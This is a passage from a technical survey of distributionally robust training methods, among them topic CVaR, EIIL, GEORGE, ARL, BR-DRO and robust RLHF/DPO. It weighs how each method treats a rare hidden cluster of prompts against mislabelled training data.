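This result is stronger than DORO's, but it concerns a different kind of protection. A small limit on the average distance protects against slight changes to many inputs. To represent a test set made up only of the hidden cluster, the adversary would have to move nearly all the data into the cluster's part of the input space. A limit loose enough to allow that would also make the penalty very large.

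Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, keep the idea of trimming and then reweighting. Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, and the loss on one patient often depends on the other patients, so one can't simply sort the losses. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust two sets of weights step by step, one to reduce the influence of suspected outliers and one to emphasize the hardest remaining cases. When each example's loss doesn't depend on the other examples, their formulation includes CVaR-DORO as a special case.

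In a simulation, 90% of the training data came from a majority group, 8% from a minority and 2% from outliers. The simulation scored each model by how often it put two patients in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. In the worst group, a standard model scored about 0.55. The new method's score fluctuated widely without trimming, but was about 0.70 when the trimmed fraction, $\varepsilon$, was 0.05. Trimming more than twice the true share of outliers did no harm because the minority was larger than the trimmed fraction. The invented dataset is a much harder case, because its hidden cluster is one sixth the size of the noise.

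Kim and colleagues also chose their settings without group labels, using the loss on the worst part of the validation data. On a breast cancer dataset with 2% artificial outliers, the worst-group score of a linear model was 0.50 with standard training, 0.57 with χ²-DRO and 0.61 with their method. On a second medical dataset the three scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, with standard deviations of nearly 0.04, so the method made no clear difference there. These results show that choosing settings without group labels can work when the minority is large enough, but the models were far smaller than a language model.

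### Selecting by something other than the loss

Oh and colleagues avoid trimming by selecting examples according to the model's uncertainty. They use the entropy of its predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x),$$

which does not involve the recorded label. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to the true class and the annotator recorded the other one. The loss is 3.0, but the entropy is only 0.20. For an unfamiliar example on which the model is split evenly between two classes, both are 0.69. Selection by loss would pick the wrong label first, while selection by entropy would pick the unfamiliar example.

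Oh and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, high-entropy examples are mislabelled no more often than the data as a whole, while high-loss examples are mislabelled more often. This result can fail for a neural network that memorizes wrong labels or is overconfident. They therefore train the first model with a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on overconfidence, and average its predictions over several versions of its parameters. With 30% label noise, worst-group accuracy was 81.8% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, only one and five points below the results without added noise.

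Selecting prompts by entropy can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model confidently gives the same false answer to every question about a drug interaction, its entropy on those questions is low, so the method skips that cluster. The method also selects some prompts only because they have many acceptable answers.

Stromberg and colleagues instead repair the labels before looking for errors. They replace each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. This raised RAD's worst-group accuracy from zero to 82.3% on CelebA with 20% noise, and from 54.4% to 78.6% on CivilComments with 30% noise.

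The vote relies on the network already separating the classes well, which is least likely for a rare group. If most neighbours of a hidden cluster belong to another class, the vote overwrites the cluster's correct labels. Noisier labels require more neighbours, which makes a small cluster more likely to be outvoted. Stromberg and colleagues saw a related problem on coloured digits, where each class forms several clusters and using too many neighbours made the labels less accurate. They also used a clean validation set and a network trained on clean labels. Free-text responses would need a different repair method, since one can't take a majority vote over whole paragraphs.

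### Errors in the group labels

Labelling the groups by hand would avoid relying on losses, but group labels can be wrong too. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) kept the target labels correct and flipped the annotation of the other property that defines the groups, such as the background in a photo of a bird. They balanced the groups by upweighting the rare ones or discarding examples from the common ones.

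Their analysis has two equally common classes, each with a minority group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of all the data. If annotators get the property wrong with probability $p$, the share they mark as a given minority group is

$$\tilde\pi = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right).$$

With $\pi_0 = 1\%$ and $p = 10\%$, this is 5.8%, and fewer than one in six of the marked examples belong to the group. Balancing should give each of the four groups 25% of the weight. The true minority group instead gets

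$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\tilde\pi} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12-\tilde\pi\right)},$$

which is 7.0% at $p = 5\%$ and 3.9% at $p = 10\%$. For a linear model and idealized data, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily towards ERM's as $p$ rises to one half.

Annotation noise affected results mainly on the benchmarks with unbalanced groups. On MultiNLI, RAD, which uses no group labels in training, matched the methods that do at 5% noise and beat them at 10%. It also beat them at 10% on CelebA. Noise had little effect on Waterbirds and CivilComments because the data for retraining were already fairly balanced. Stromberg and colleagues conclude that a method must ignore the annotations altogether to be robust to noise in them.

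That advice holds only when the target labels are clean. In their experiments on CelebA, flipping 20% of the target labels reduced RAD's worst-group accuracy to zero, while upweighting with correct group labels still reached 82.7%. The better choice depends on whether the target labels or the group labels have more errors.

Even rough group labels may help a developer who suspects a particular topic. Suppose a classifier that looks only at the prompts tags all 500 pairs in the hidden cluster, but also 5% of the other 99,500. The cluster then makes up only 9% of the 5,475 tagged pairs. But if the false tags are unrelated to label quality, only about 150 tagged pairs have wrong labels. Upweighting the tagged pairs therefore gives the cluster more than three times as much weight as the wrong labels, whereas selecting by loss gave the cluster one sixth as much weight as the wrong labels.

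## Experiments with learned partitions

A rough classifier that looks only at prompts can protect a hidden cluster from label noise because it gives weight to similar prompts together. Several methods aim for the same protection when nobody can name a topic to look for. An algorithm divides the training data into groups, or an adversary picks them during training, and training then concentrates on the groups where the model does worst. If wrong labels are randomly distributed, they share no feature, so an adversary limited to groups defined by simple features cannot select them without also selecting many correctly labelled examples. It can still select a hidden cluster if the cluster's prompts resemble one another.

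Experiments mostly support this idea when the label errors are random. But some methods put so few restrictions on their groups that they end up selecting the examples a first model gets wrong, as JTT does. There is also little evidence that any method can isolate a group in text as rare as the hidden cluster.

### Cell size, scattered errors and systematic errors

Suppose an algorithm divides the invented dataset into cells of similar prompts, and Group DRO uses the cells as groups. The table shows some possible cells. Except in the second row, about 3% of the pairs outside the cluster have wrong labels, as in the whole dataset. The last two columns show how the weight would split if the adversary put all of it on the row's cell.

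| Cell | Pairs | Mean loss | Weight on hidden cluster | Weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cluster prompts and 100 others | 500 | 1.66 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 150 wrong labels and 350 ordinary pairs | 500 | 1.04 | 0% | 30% |
| All 500 cluster prompts and 4,500 others | 5,000 | 0.46 | 10% | 2.7% |
| All 500 cluster prompts and 9,500 others | 10,000 | 0.37 | 5% | 2.9% |
| No cluster prompts | any | 0.28 | 0% | 3% |

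The cell with 400 cluster prompts has by far the highest mean loss, and training on it gives the cluster 80% of the weight. When the adversary weighted individual pairs by their loss, the cluster could get at most one seventh of the weight.

A larger cell dilutes the cluster. In a cell of 5,000 pairs, the whole cluster raises the mean loss only from 0.28 to 0.46. A cell of harmless prompts with longer or more varied answers could easily rank higher. For example, its mean would be 0.48 if its ordinary pairs had a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

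Very small cells have the same problem as single examples. With five pairs per cell, about five of the 20,000 cells would contain three wrong labels by chance. Those cells would have a mean loss of 1.88, higher than the 1.64 of a cell with four cluster prompts and one ordinary pair. With 500 pairs per cell, even the noisiest of 200 random cells would have a mean loss of only about 0.35. The best cell size is therefore close to the size of the cluster, which the developer doesn't know.

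In the second row, the errors are not random. An annotator may have misunderstood one kind of question, or a faulty script may have cut off the answers from one source. These wrong labels share a feature, so they look like a neglected group. With 30% wrong labels, a cell of 500 has a mean loss of 1.04 and outranks a cluster diluted among 5,000 pairs. With more than about 52%, it would also outrank the cell with 400 cluster prompts. Restricting the adversary to simple groups doesn't prevent this, but it makes the mistake easier to notice. A developer who read 50 pairs from the selected cell would find about 15 wrong labels.

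### Topic CVaR: groups from the words, and a baseline for difficulty

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, took their groups from a topic model. They trained small transformer language models on a mixture of newspaper sentences and Yelp reviews, mostly of restaurants, and tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32. With the same number of review sentences, but enough news added to make up 90% of the training data, ordinary training gave a perplexity of 43.

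CVaR over single sentences made the results much worse. Ungrammatical sentences are among the least probable, so their losses are among the highest. Oren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy language of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and extremely rare. At a low enough $\alpha$, CVaR is the highest loss among the six. The model minimizes it by giving every sentence the same probability, so it produces the ungrammatical sentence as often as any other. In the real experiment at $\alpha = 0.2$, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 for every mixture of news and reviews.

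Topic CVaR lets the adversary change only the mix of topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model, assigns each word to a topic, and each sentence goes to the topic that fits its words best. Let $\hat p(z)$ be the share of topic $z$ in the training data and $p(z)$ the share that the adversary gives it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{p} \sum_z p(z)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \mid z}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] - H_z\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(z) \le \frac{\hat p(z)}{\alpha},\;\; \sum_z p(z) = 1.$$

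The term $H_z$ is the topic's inherent difficulty, the average loss that a perfect model of that topic would still have. Without $H_z$, the adversary would give more weight to topics whose sentences are hard to predict, even if the model could not improve on them. In this dataset, news is less predictable than reviews, and without $H_z$ training focused almost entirely on news.

Oren and colleagues estimated the inherent difficulty of each topic, which is unknown, from the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, with a separate model for each topic. An error that is the same for every topic doesn't matter, because only the differences between topics affect which one ranks worst.

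The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of sentences and look up their topics.
2. Update running estimates of each topic's share and of its loss above the baseline.
3. Sort the topics from worst to best, and give each the maximum share $\hat p(z)/\alpha$ until the total reaches 1.
4. Update the model, weighting each sentence by $p(z)/\hat p(z)$ for its topic.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and three topics, ordered from worst to best, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data. The worst topic gets a share of 0.5, the next gets the remaining 0.5, and the third gets nothing. Sentences in the worst topic then have five times their ordinary weight, and those in the next have 2.5 times. Small values of $\alpha$ made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never set it below 0.2. They also kept every topic at no less than a tenth of its ordinary weight.

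When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing about half of the increase caused by the added news. A version given the source corpus of each sentence did only slightly better. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

This is good evidence that a restriction to topics can protect a language model from garbled text. But the neglected group was large and easy to recognize, with 500,000 sentences on a distinctive subject. Oren and colleagues also used only ten topics. With ten topics of equal size, the hidden cluster would fall in a cell of 10,000 pairs and raise that cell's mean loss only to 0.37.

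The baseline might also help with some systematic errors. Suppose the wrong labels in the noisy 500-pair cell are responses to unrelated prompts, and a developer fits a baseline model on half of each cell and measures its loss on the other half. The baseline cannot predict the unrelated responses either, so its loss on the cell is also about 1.04, and subtracting it leaves nothing. In the cell with 400 cluster prompts, a baseline that learned the cluster would have a loss of about 0.22, and subtracting that leaves 1.44. The correction fails if the errors follow a consistent rule that the baseline can learn, or if the cluster has too few examples to learn from.

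### Partitions built from a first model

EIIL and GEORGE build their partitions from a model trained by ERM. EIIL was the method that did well on one set of coloured digits and discarded the right feature on the other. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, give each training example its own probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first of two environments. Let $z_i$ be the first model's score for example $i$, and let $s$ be a factor that multiplies all the scores. EIIL holds the first model fixed and chooses the $q_i$ to maximize

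$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\frac1n\sum_i q_i\,\ell(s z_i, y_i)\right| + \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\frac1n\sum_i (1-q_i)\,\ell(s z_i, y_i)\right| \quad\text{at } s = 1.$$

If a model suited an environment perfectly, making all its predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower its loss there, so the derivative would be zero. EIIL therefore searches for the two environments that the first model suits least. A second model then trains on them with Group DRO or with IRM, which looks for features that are stable across environments.

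For two classes and the usual logistic loss, one can solve this maximization by hand. More confidence lowers the loss on every example the model classifies correctly and raises it on every example it gets wrong. The sum is therefore largest when all the errors are in one environment and all the correct predictions are in the other. The objective does not require the members of an environment to resemble one another. EIIL's partition then matches JTT's division into error set and remainder, and Creager and colleagues report that a faster version of their method produced exactly this split on CivilComments. In the invented dataset, one environment would therefore consist mostly of mislabelled examples.

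With the original labels, EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments. Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6% and 69.8%.

EIIL's good results on the coloured digits depended on label noise. In that dataset 25% of the labels are wrong, and Creager and colleagues also tested other shares. With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments, but with less than 10% it failed and ERM did well. More noise helped because it made shape a less reliable guide to the label than colour, so the first model relied on colour, as EIIL requires.

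This test provides little evidence about ordinary labelling mistakes. At 25% noise, shape agrees with the recorded label for only 75% of the training images, but colour agrees for 85%, so colour must follow the recorded label even where that label is wrong. A model that relies on colour will therefore match most of the flipped labels. In a photograph of a bird, the background does not depend on the annotator's mistake. A waterbird on water with the label "landbird" looks like an exception to the shortcut, and EIIL would group it with the real exceptions.

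GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), takes the activations of the first model's second-to-last layer, reduces them to one or two dimensions, and clusters each class separately. It then uses the clusters as the groups in Group DRO, which minimizes the highest mean loss of any cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. They therefore split each cluster into five parts and kept a part as a new cluster only if it was better separated than before and had a minimum number of examples. The minimum matters because very small clusters made Group DRO unstable.

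The table compares GEORGE's clusters with known subclasses. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the rare group, and recall is the share of the rare group that is in the cluster. GEORGE reached at least the listed values in the stated share of training runs.

| Dataset | Rare group | Share of its class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits below 5 or not, with most 8s removed | The digit 8 | 1.2% | 80% | 54% | 74% |
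| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 100% | 19% | 91% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 100% | 14% | 88% |
| Skin lesions | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 77% | 92% |

The digit 8 is the closest match to the hidden cluster, since it makes up about 0.5% of training images. GEORGE usually found it, and accuracy on the worst digit rose from 93.9% to 95.7%, compared with 96.8% when the true digits were used as groups. Prompts may not form clusters as clear as those of handwritten digits.

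GEORGE's high recall on Waterbirds and CelebA is less impressive than it seems. For these datasets, GEORGE reduced each example's representation to a single number, which measures how far the example lies towards or beyond the boundary between the classes. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially picks the examples that the first model got wrong or nearly wrong. On Waterbirds, the precision and recall are almost the same as those of JTT's error set, which are 19% and 88%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA.

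Sohoni and colleagues argue that a failing group must be separable to some degree from the rest of its class, because the model would give two groups the same predictions if their final-layer representations were identical. But the same argument applies to mislabelled examples, which also lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. GEORGE could therefore place them in the same cluster as a rare group. The experiments used the datasets' own labels and do not test for this.

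Finding a group may not be enough to help it. In the skin lesion experiment, GEORGE almost perfectly separated photographs of benign lesions that included a coloured patch from those that didn't, but performance on the lesions without a patch did not improve. Using the true groups did not improve it either, so these images were probably just harder to classify.

### Adversaries limited to simple features

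The other two methods train the adversary together with the model. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, the adversary is a function $f_\phi$ that gives each example a score between 0 and 1 from its input and label. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}.$$

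The extra weights sum to $n$, as do the ordinary weights, so a small group can get at most slightly more than half of the total weight. A group is "computationally identifiable" if some function in the adversary's family picks out exactly its members. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small tabular datasets. A more flexible adversary could select finer groups but might overfit to outliers.

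Lahoti and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, ARL raised the AUC in the smallest demographic group from 0.875 to 0.942. The smallest group gained about 0.01 on the law school admissions and COMPAS datasets, but the AUC in the worst-performing group on COMPAS fell from 0.674 to 0.658. The researchers used no group labels for tuning, which makes the gain on Adult more convincing than if they had tuned on a labelled validation set.

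Part of that gain probably came from balancing the labels, as with JTT. Only 23% of people in Adult have the positive label, and ARL gave high weights even to people with that label whom it already classified correctly. When Lahoti and colleagues weighted people by the rarity of their demographic group, the AUC in the smallest group was 0.883, and it rose to 0.932 when they weighted by the rarity of the group and label together.

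In a noise test on Adult, Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of the training labels and compared ARL with the χ² method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which weights examples by loss. The two methods performed about equally well up to 20% noise, the robustness level set for the χ² method. Beyond that, the χ² method's performance fell sharply. ARL also got worse with noise, and Lahoti and colleagues conclude that neither method can distinguish a model's mistake from a wrong label.

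One reason may be that ARL's adversary takes the label as an input. Random label errors share no feature in the other inputs alone, but they can share one among examples with the same label. For example, people mislabelled as high earners tend to have the education and working hours of low earners. A linear adversary can give high scores to this combination of label and features. For fine-tuning, an adversary that is given only the prompt would avoid this problem.

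*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) puts a stronger limit on the adversary. The method, BR-DRO, assumes that among examples with the same label, a simple function can pick out the rare group. "Bitrate" refers to the amount of information needed to describe that function. The adversary maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (\ell_i - \eta)\,w(f(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \beta\,C(w), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's last-layer representation of the input, $\eta$ a threshold and $C(w)$ a penalty for complexity. In one version, $w$ is a linear function passed through a sigmoid, with a penalty on large coefficients. In the other, it is a small network with a penalty on the information that passes through it.

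With $\beta = 0$ and no restriction on $w$, the adversary would give a weight of 1 to every example with a loss above $\eta$, as CVaR does. A simple $w$ has to give similar examples similar weights. In the invented dataset with $\eta = 0.5$, selecting the cell with 400 cluster prompts would raise the adversary's objective, because the cell's mean loss is 1.66. Selecting a typical cell with a mean loss of 0.28 would lower it, so the wrong labels in that cell would get little weight.

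The paper also compares BR-DRO with other methods on the original labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| GEORGE | 77.3% | 64.9% | not tested |
| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| BR-DRO, better of two versions | 86.4% | 80.9% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

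BR-DRO was much better than CVaR, but no better than JTT. It had a small advantage over JTT when the researchers measured CivilComments on 72 groups, including groups defined by two identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Worst-group accuracy was 62.9% for BR-DRO, 60.5% for JTT and 63.0% for Group DRO. The figures in the table also depend on validation data with group labels. When settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, BR-DRO reached at most 69.3% on Waterbirds and 55.8% on CelebA.

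BR-DRO's advantage is clearer when training labels are noisy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, BR-DRO and JTT had about equal worst-group accuracy without added noise, but when the researchers flipped varying shares of the training labels, BR-DRO did significantly better than JTT and CVaR on both datasets. In a synthetic dataset with flipped labels, JTT gave most of its extra weight to the mislabelled points, and the model memorized them. BR-DRO with an adversary that could use only a few features gave extra weight only to the minority group.

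*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also examines which examples get the most weight, treating the 10% with the highest weights as the predicted minority. On Waterbirds and CelebA, BR-DRO had the highest precision, and its recall matched JTT's late in training. When the researchers weakened the complexity penalty, both measures fell nearly to CVaR's level, which is good evidence that the restriction was responsible for BR-DRO's results. The 10% cutoff limits any method's precision on Waterbirds to about 50%, because only about 5% of the training images go against the background cue.

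In principle, the restriction does not stop BR-DRO's adversary from singling out mislabelled examples. The adversary sees the label and a representation trained to separate the classes, so a linear function could pick out landbirds labelled "waterbird". The paper acknowledges that if the adversary can separate mislabelled points cleanly, they will dominate the objective and the model will memorize them.

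### Partitions from pretrained embeddings and descriptions

Groups can also come from clustering a pretrained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. These embeddings do not depend on a first model's errors on the task. In 2020, Sohoni and colleagues used embeddings from an image network trained on a very large dataset. On CelebA, the best cluster for blond men now had a precision of 93% and a recall of 68%, and GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% reached with true groups. On the other three datasets, the pretrained embeddings did worse, and the rare 8s never formed their own cluster.

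On every dataset, including CelebA, the first model's own features scored best on the usual measure of cluster separation, so the measure would not have helped anyone choose an embedding. A developer without group labels could therefore easily pick one in which the hidden cluster is invisible.

Researchers have since applied similar recipes to newer models. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) clusters the embeddings of a pretrained model for tables within each class, and selects the adapted model by its accuracy on the worst estimated group. For language-model fine-tuning, *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method called CluSTER, which groups training examples by the direction in which they would change the model. For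 each token it computes

$$g_t = (p_t - 1)\,h_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token and $h_t$ is the model's final internal state at that position. It averages these vectors over the response, scales the result to length 1, clusters the examples with $k$-means and balances sampling across the clusters.

The scaling removes the overall size of the error, so two examples are not clustered together just because both have a high loss. This should help keep scattered mislabelled examples apart. However, the method is designed to reduce overfitting rather than protect the worst group, and $k$-means was among the methods that missed small clusters in Sohoni and colleagues' tests.

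*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison on text. Its method combines an embedding of each text with the current model's predictions and links similar examples into "slices". A language model then writes new training examples for labels that are underrepresented in a slice. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets with five to ten known groups.

| Method | Disaster tweets | Business reviews | Hate speech |
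|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 68.7% | 79.4% | 52.0% |
| GEORGE | 70.4% | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 71.5% | 76.7% | 54.9% |
| AIA² | 71.8% | 80.9% | 57.7% |

AIA² was the best method on all three datasets, but it beat the next best by at most 1.5 points, and the comparison did not include ordinary ERM. The hate speech test set has 1,500 texts in eight groups, so one point in an average-sized group is about two texts. The groups are also far larger than the hidden cluster.

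Label noise could be a problem for AIA² because it bases new examples on the highest-loss examples in a slice. If one of those has a wrong label, the method may add two or three paraphrases with the same wrong label.

Other work tests whether an algorithm can find a failing group, without necessarily training on it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some margin and whose members are as coherent as possible. The coherence requirement excludes groups of examples with scattered labelling errors, but not those with systematic ones. The paper recommends looking for slices in separate validation data, which the network cannot have memorized.

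*CB-SLICE* (2026) builds its slices from misclassified images only and measures what share of each slice's ten most typical members belong to a known failing group. On Waterbirds, this share was up to about 65 percentage points higher than for GEORGE. Ten typical examples may be enough for a person to recognize a problem, but they don't show how much of the group the method found, which matters for reweighting.

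Written descriptions can also define the groups. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that strongly activate a class, has a vision-language model describe them, and uses the most frequent descriptions to sort the training images into groups for DRO. It reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that activate a class and also trains with DRO on the resulting groups. It reports better results than earlier methods on CelebA and comparable ones on Waterbirds. The misleading cue in both datasets can be named in a word or two.

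Most experiments with learned partitions use images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier methods for finding slices covered only a few narrow language tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and that errors are much harder to define in generated text. It therefore looks for groups of text on which one language model does better than another.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal representations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B could be used to recognize known slices, or subgroups, of a toxicity dataset. An algorithm chose which comments a person should label as inside or outside a slice. A few hundred labels were enough to detect comments that mention women or Christians with high accuracy. Some slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness or disagreement, were much harder to detect, and a simple classifier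 improved little on them with fewer than 1,000 labels. A small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy on the disagreement slice with 250 labels, but accuracy also counts comments correctly left out, so it does not show how much of a rare slice the classifier finds. Prompts that share a topic are probably similar to the slices that mention women or Christians, while prompts that share only a way of phrasing a request may be as hard to group as the slices based on reactions.

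## Fine-tuning language models for worst-case prompts

Most experiments with learned partitions used classifiers, where each input has one recorded label and one loss. Fine-tuning with RLHF or DPO has more sources of bad outcomes. The model may handle a certain prompt badly every time, it may sample a bad response by chance, or an annotator may have preferred the wrong response. Researchers have written worst-case objectives for all three, but protecting a hidden cluster of prompts requires taking the worst case over prompts or groups of prompts.

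Several of these methods have improved language models on new test data or on hard prompts. None of the experiments measured harm on a cluster held out from both training and tuning.

### Worst responses, worst episodes and worst prompts

Let $G(x,Y)$ be the reward for response $Y$ to prompt $x$, less the penalty for drift. For rewards, CVaR is the mean of the lowest fraction $\alpha$, so the adversary chooses weights that make the weighted reward as low as possible:

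$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(x,Y)\,G(x,Y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w(x,Y) \le \frac1\alpha,\;\; \mathbb{E}[w(x,Y)] = 1.$$

Extra restrictions on the weights turn this into different objectives:

| Worst case over | Extra restriction on the weights | Objective to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to each prompt | They average 1 for every prompt | $\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big]$ |
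| Episodes (prompt and response together) | None | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))$ over all $x$ and $Y$ |
| Prompts | All responses to a prompt have the same weight | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[G(x,Y) \mid x]\big)$ |

Liu and colleagues take the worst case over responses. The adversary can't move weight between prompts, so a rare cluster keeps only its ordinary share of the weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even complete failure on a cluster with 0.5% of the prompts lowers this objective by at most 0.005.

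The earlier example compared a model that fails every prompt once in 200 attempts with a model that always fails the same one prompt in 200. Suppose a good response has a reward of 1 and a bad one has a reward of 0, we ignore the penalty for drift, and $\alpha = 0.005$.

| Objective | Fails every prompt once in 200 attempts | Always fails one prompt in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.995 | 0.995 |
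| Worst responses, averaged over prompts | 0 | 0.995 |
| Worst episodes | 0 | 0 |
| Worst prompts | 0.995 | 0 |

The objective over responses gives a nearly perfect score to the model with the hidden cluster and the lowest possible score to the other model. The objective over episodes doesn't distinguish between the two models. Only the objective over prompts scores the model with the hidden cluster worse.

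In practice, the last two objectives differ only if the model samples several responses per prompt.

### Training on the lowest-scoring episodes

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) to continue a text in a positive or non-toxic way. A fixed reward model scores the responses. Training starts with whole batches, so that the model also learns from successful responses, then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.

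The table gives GPT-2's scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts. Higher is better, and the ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments (non-toxicity) | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (non-toxicity) | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

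The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between runs, but the gain on film reviews is less certain. The risk-averse method also did better in a single run with GPT-J on film reviews, with −1.11 against −1.51.

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring harm on hard prompts, but it did not withhold a cluster from training. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and hostile film reviews are common in such data. The result shows that training on low-scoring episodes helps with a familiar kind of hard prompt.

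Chaudhary and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 on the film reviews. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the mean reward over all test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. Even at 0.2, a cluster with 0.5% of the prompts can get at most 2.5% of the weight.

Risk-averse training fixes $\alpha$ in advance. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an extra input, so a user can choose the degree of caution later. A small network predicts the CVaR threshold for each prompt and risk level, so the method compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. If a model answers a prompt badly every time, the threshold for that prompt falls too. They report that, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, one adjustable model performed about as well as models trained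 separately for each risk level. This comparison tests control over the risk level and doesn't measure harm on a withheld cluster.

### Robust RLHF and DPO

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, take the worst case over the data distribution itself. Their method allows any distribution $\mathcal D$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $\mathcal D_0$. It first trains a robust reward model $r$ on preference pairs,

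$$\min_r \; \max_{\mathcal D:\, d(\mathcal D, \mathcal D_0)\le\rho}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

and then uses that reward model to train a robust policy, that is, the language model itself:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\mathcal D:\, d(\mathcal D, \mathcal D_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,Y\sim\pi}\big[G(x,Y)\big].$$

Robust DPO skips the reward model and puts the DPO loss into the first formula.

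The distance $d$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. In a batch of $n$ pairs with losses $\ell_i$, the adversary solves

$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\Big|q_i-\frac1n\Big|\le\rho,\;\; q_i\ge0,\;\; \sum_i q_i=1.$$

The adversary does best by taking a total weight of $\rho$ from the pairs with the lowest losses and giving all of it to the pair with the highest loss. With ten equally weighted pairs and $\rho = 0.2$, the worst pair's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the weights of the two pairs with the lowest losses fall from 0.1 to 0.

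CVaR limits every example to $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight, but this adversary has no such cap, so it is more sensitive to wrong labels. In the invented dataset, with batches of 64 and $\rho = 0.2$, the worst pair in a batch gets 22% of the weight and usually has a wrong label. On average, pairs with wrong labels get about 20% of the weight, compared with 3% in ordinary training, and the hidden cluster gets 1.3%, compared with 0.5%.

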